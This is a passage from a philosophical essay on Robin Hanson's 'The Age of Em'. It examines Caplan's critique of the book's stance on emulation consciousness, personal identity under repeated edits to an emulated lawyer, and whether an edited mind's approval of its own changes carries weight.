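The point about wiring is strong, but it applies only to copies that leave out the chemistry. The more detailed models that Sandberg and Bostrom described would include neuromodulation, so for those the point is only that they would take more resources to build and run. The argument about desire is weaker. If software reproduced everything that neurons and chemicals do to one another, it would send the signals that move the lawyer's hands to the keyboard, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum could deny that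 the software was really motivated, but it would still write the contract.

If, as he argues, motivation depends on things feeling good or bad, then an employer who edited the lawyer to dull her feelings and make her easier to manage could end her complaints but also leave her without the motivation to work.

### Caplan's charge and Hanson's reply

Hanson says that *The Age of Em* sets aside whether emulations are conscious. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described an emulation by its behaviour, as a model that "acts the same in the same situation". In a 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan accused him of only pretending to avoid the philosophy. Caplan thought the whole book tacitly assumed that emulations are "just as human as you or me", citing how little it says about biological humans. In a later summary on Econlib, he wrote that a truly agnostic author would have given biological humans about half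 the book, whereas Hanson gave them about 2%.

Hanson replied that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said a book that kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found the second claim bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

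Caplan is right that this would be a major event, and Hanson's choice of subject suggests where his sympathies lie. But most of Hanson's forecasts don't need emulations to be conscious. An emulation that drafts contracts and accepts low pay would push down lawyers' wages even if it felt nothing. Consciousness matters to his claims about whether emulations' lives would be worth living.

Hanson assumes that emulations would go on behaving like humans in a world no human has lived in. He can't support that by showing that they behave like humans on familiar tasks, so he has to appeal to their structure and to his view that the brain is too tangled for anyone to change much. Each successful edit to an emulation therefore makes his forecasts less reliable.

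Caplan also doubted that emulations would resemble people for long. He expected a large majority to be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because most people and their laws wouldn't treat them as human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. On this view, people who knew something was a machine wouldn't care how well it scored on either scale.

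### How many edits leave the same person

An emulation could be human and conscious without being the person who was scanned. Chalmers points out that an identical twin with exactly the same organisation would still be somebody else, so similarity alone isn't enough to make two people the same person. He imagines scanning a man called Dave without harming him, so that the living man and a digital copy both exist. It is natural to say that the living man is Dave. If the copy isn't Dave then, it is hard to see how killing the living man would make it Dave.

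Chalmers considers replacing 1% of a person's brain each month for 100 months. If the person survives every step, they survive the whole process. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that gradual replacement and scanning followed by copying are equivalent as far as identity goes, so anyone who accepts gradual replacement should also accept scanning and copying. Chalmers says he is unsure and would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain.

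Editing raises the same puzzle, except that each step changes something. Suppose each edit preserves 99% of the lawyer's memories, habits and values. Each version would closely resemble the one before, but after 69 edits she would share only about half of them with the woman the firm scanned, and after 100 about 37%. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that in cases like this there may be no fact about exactly when one person becomes another, and that the degree of connection is what matters.

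According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. If the firm kept an unedited copy of the lawyer in storage, that copy would be a closer match than the edited one at work. If the firm then deleted the stored copy, the edited one might, oddly, become the lawyer without changing.

People give some traits more weight than others when judging whether someone is still the same person. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of patients with degenerative diseases. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person in cases of frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. They were less likely to feel this in cases of Alzheimer's disease, which is better known for destroying memory. By that standard, the lawyer's husband might still recognise her after she had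 lost her interest in promotion and many of her memories, but not after an edit that made her cruel. However, relatives' judgements can't prove whether the original person survives.

### When the edited mind approves

The firm might ask the edited lawyer whether she is still herself and glad of the change. Her answer would count for little, as would consent given after an edit, because someone who no longer feels fear is unlikely to miss it.

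Suppose the firm edits one copy of the lawyer to love drafting and care for nothing else, and another to despise the law and love gardening. Each could sincerely say that the edit had revealed her true self. At most one can be right about what the original lawyer wanted, so a copy's sincere approval isn't enough to show that she is right.

The edited lawyer's approval would count for more if the edit had left her judgement alone and she had wanted the change beforehand, knowing what it would do. The firm could restore an unedited copy, show it a record of the edited one's life and ask again. If the two disagreed, neither would be a neutral judge. The unedited lawyer might fear losing things she wouldn't miss, while the edited one might no longer see why they had mattered. People face a milder version of this when they decide whether to have children, because parenthood can change the values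 they would use to judge the decision. But parents usually choose that change themselves, and nobody else decides what they will think of it afterwards.
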